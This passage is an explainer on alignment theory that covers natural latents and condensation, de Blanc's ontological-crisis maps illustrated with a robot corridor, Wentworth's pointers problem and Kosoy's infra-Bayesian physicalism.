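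Eisenstat proves that two nearly perfect condensations of the same variables must contain approximately the same concepts. A concept here includes a notebook and all the notebooks with broader tags needed to interpret it. Gillen and Chiang (2026) show in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which a single notebook holds all the shared information. Condensation can also describe hierarchies, such as clusters of data points that form larger clusters.

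Perfect condensation isn't always possible. Suppose two bits are independent coin tosses, and a third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the three bits are independent, so no notebook can usefully serve two questions, and each bit needs its own. A visitor who asks about all three then has to read 3 bits to learn 2 bits of information. Demski adds that the theory counts only the text fetched, not the time the clerk takes to work out the answers. The natural latents theorem doesn't account for computation either.

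Concepts may also correspond without matching one to one. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) considers a random walk, in which each position is one random step from the last. One agent summarises the walk by recording its position at the midpoint, then at a point within each half, and so on, while another divides it at different points. No variable in one summary matches a single variable in the other, but an agent can estimate each variable fairly well from a few in the other summary. A translator would then have to replace one variable with several.

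Kirchner tested the scoring rule on features extracted from small language models and similar data. A sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's activity using a few features at a time, recovered 86% of the possible savings on data with seven planted yes-or-no concepts. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most, did better on a task where the shared fact was which of 50 words had appeared first. Methods therefore seem to score better when their features resemble the concepts in the data. Kirchner didn't test Eisenstat's central claim that two good condensations of the same data agree.

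### When an agent replaces its own model

An agent faces a similar translation problem when it adopts a finer model of the world. Its goals assign values to the states of the old model, so it can't plan with the new model until it has worked out how those goals apply to the new states.

In "Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems", de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one from old states to new ones and one in the other direction. The maps can be probabilistic, since one old state may correspond to several new ones. If the two models differed only in their labels, the agent could translate a state into the other model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get the same prediction as before. If they differ in other ways, the predictions may not match. De Blanc measures this mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits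 needed to encode outcomes using the wrong probabilities, and chooses the maps that minimise it. The agent then gives each new state the average value of the old states it maps to.

Suppose a robot's old model divides a corridor into three places: left, middle and right. The robot's goal is to be at the left end, and it can try to move one place in either direction. Its new model splits each place into two squares, numbered 1 to 6 from left to right. The robot's wheels are imprecise, so each move is equally likely to leave it on either square of the place it reaches.

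The best maps send squares 1 and 2 to "left", 3 and 4 to "middle", and 5 and 6 to "right". The reverse map sends "left" to square 1 or 2 with equal probability, and likewise for the others. Starting from square 1, the new model predicts that a move to the right leads to square 3 or 4. Translating square 1 to "left", moving to "middle" and translating back gives the same two squares with the same probabilities. The mismatch is zero for every state and both actions, and no other pair of maps achieves this. The robot should therefore value squares 1 and 2.

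The answer is much less clear if the robot can't choose a direction. Suppose it can only wander, which takes it left or right with equal probability, or stay in the same place, where its wheels still leave it on either square with equal probability. Swapping the two ends in both maps then changes none of the predictions. The robot should stop on square 1 or 2 under one translation and on square 5 or 6 under the other, and both translations have a mismatch of zero. A lamp at the left end that appears in both models would show which translation is right. Without a shared feature that distinguishes the ends, the old model's dynamics don't determine what its goal means in the new one.

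If no maps fit exactly, the procedure gives a compromise. A new state that maps to "left" half the time and "middle" half the time gets half the value of the left end. The agent never had a preference about such a state, and good predictions can't supply one, though the compromise may still be sensible. The robot's old goal also gives squares 1 and 2 the same value because the old model didn't distinguish them. If square 1 turned out to have a charger and square 2 a hole, the translation couldn't show which one the designer had wanted.

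Natural latents suggest a way to choose goals that an agent can keep when its model changes. Wentworth and Lorell propose that scientists could use them to find concepts that will carry over to later theories, much as Newtonian gravity remains an approximation to general relativity. An agent could define its goals using variables that it can read from several separate observations. If its new model made the same predictions about those observations and explained how they were related, the old variables would be functions of the new ones. The robot in the symmetrical corridor has no such guarantee, because none of its observations reveal which end is the left.

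### Goals about things nobody observes

Wentworth described a related difficulty in the 2020 post "The Pointers Problem". What people value depends on latent variables in their own models of the world. For example, someone may want a forest to survive after they die, although they will never observe whether it does and have no particular arrangement of atoms in mind. Another agent that wants to help them has to find out what, if anything, in its own model corresponds to the forest.

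The concept of a forest is probably easy to translate between models, because many separate observations reveal whether a forest is there. A person's idea of a fair society is harder to determine from observations, and someone who wants to please a ghost may be referring to nothing. If the other agent's model predicts everything the person sees without including a ghost, the agent can't learn from their matching predictions what to do instead.

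Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy introduced in 2021, is meant to avoid the need to translate goals from one physical ontology to another. Her test for whether an encrypted program is running is based on this theory. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of just one, which lets an agent leave some questions open. In the physicalist version, each hypothesis also has its own space of physical states, which might describe particles in one hypothesis and fields in another, and it specifies how those states relate to the outputs of programs. A mathematical procedure called the bridge transform then determines which programs are running under each hypothesis. The agent's goals refer only to which programs run and what they output, so they have the same meaning under every hypothesis. To use the theory, someone would have to express everything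 the agent cares about in terms of programs, and a forest is no easier to define that way. Kosoy's original version also requires that running an additional program never makes an outcome worse, so the agent can't treat the mere running of a program as bad.
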